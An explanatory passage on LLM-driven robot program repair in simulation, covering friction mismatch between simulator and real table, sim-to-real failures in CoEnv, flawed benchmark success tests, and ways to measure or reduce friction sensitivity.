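The repair loop can make a good program worse. At a speed of 0.69 m/s, the block would slide 6 cm on the real table and stop at the goal. In the simulator, it slides only 3 cm, so the program fails. The feedback would be that the block stopped 3 cm short, and the model would probably raise the speed towards 1.0 m/s.

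In *CoEnv*, passing in simulation did not guarantee success on the real robots, even though the simulator copied the real workspace. The software assigns physical attributes to objects by category, so two blocks with different surfaces could receive the same values. A program has to pass in the simulator before it reaches the robots, but 15 of 50 real trials still failed. The paper lists small differences between simulated and real positions as a main cause, and the robots replay the recorded movement without correcting for them. The 70% success rate was still higher than the 50% of a version in which a model chose one action at a time, although the two versions used different models.

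The test for success can be wrong too. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audited the success tests in simulated benchmarks and found that some counted failed attempts as successes and others counted successful attempts as failures. Correcting the tests changed the published success rates. In the block example, a test that only required the block to travel at least 9 cm would accept the push at both friction values.

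A designer can make the program less sensitive to friction. If the gripper pushes the block the whole way at 0.1 m/s, the block slides only 0.6 mm after the gripper stops in the simulator and 1.3 mm on the real table. Running each program at several friction values, as domain randomization does in training, would show that the fast push is sensitive to friction. With that push, the block slides 25 cm at a friction coefficient of 0.2 and 5 cm at 1.0.

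It is also possible to measure the friction. If someone tilts a board of the same material until the block starts to slip, the coefficient is the tangent of the angle, about 22 degrees for 0.4 and 39 degrees for 0.8. (This is the friction that holds a resting block in place, which is usually a little higher than the friction on a sliding one.)
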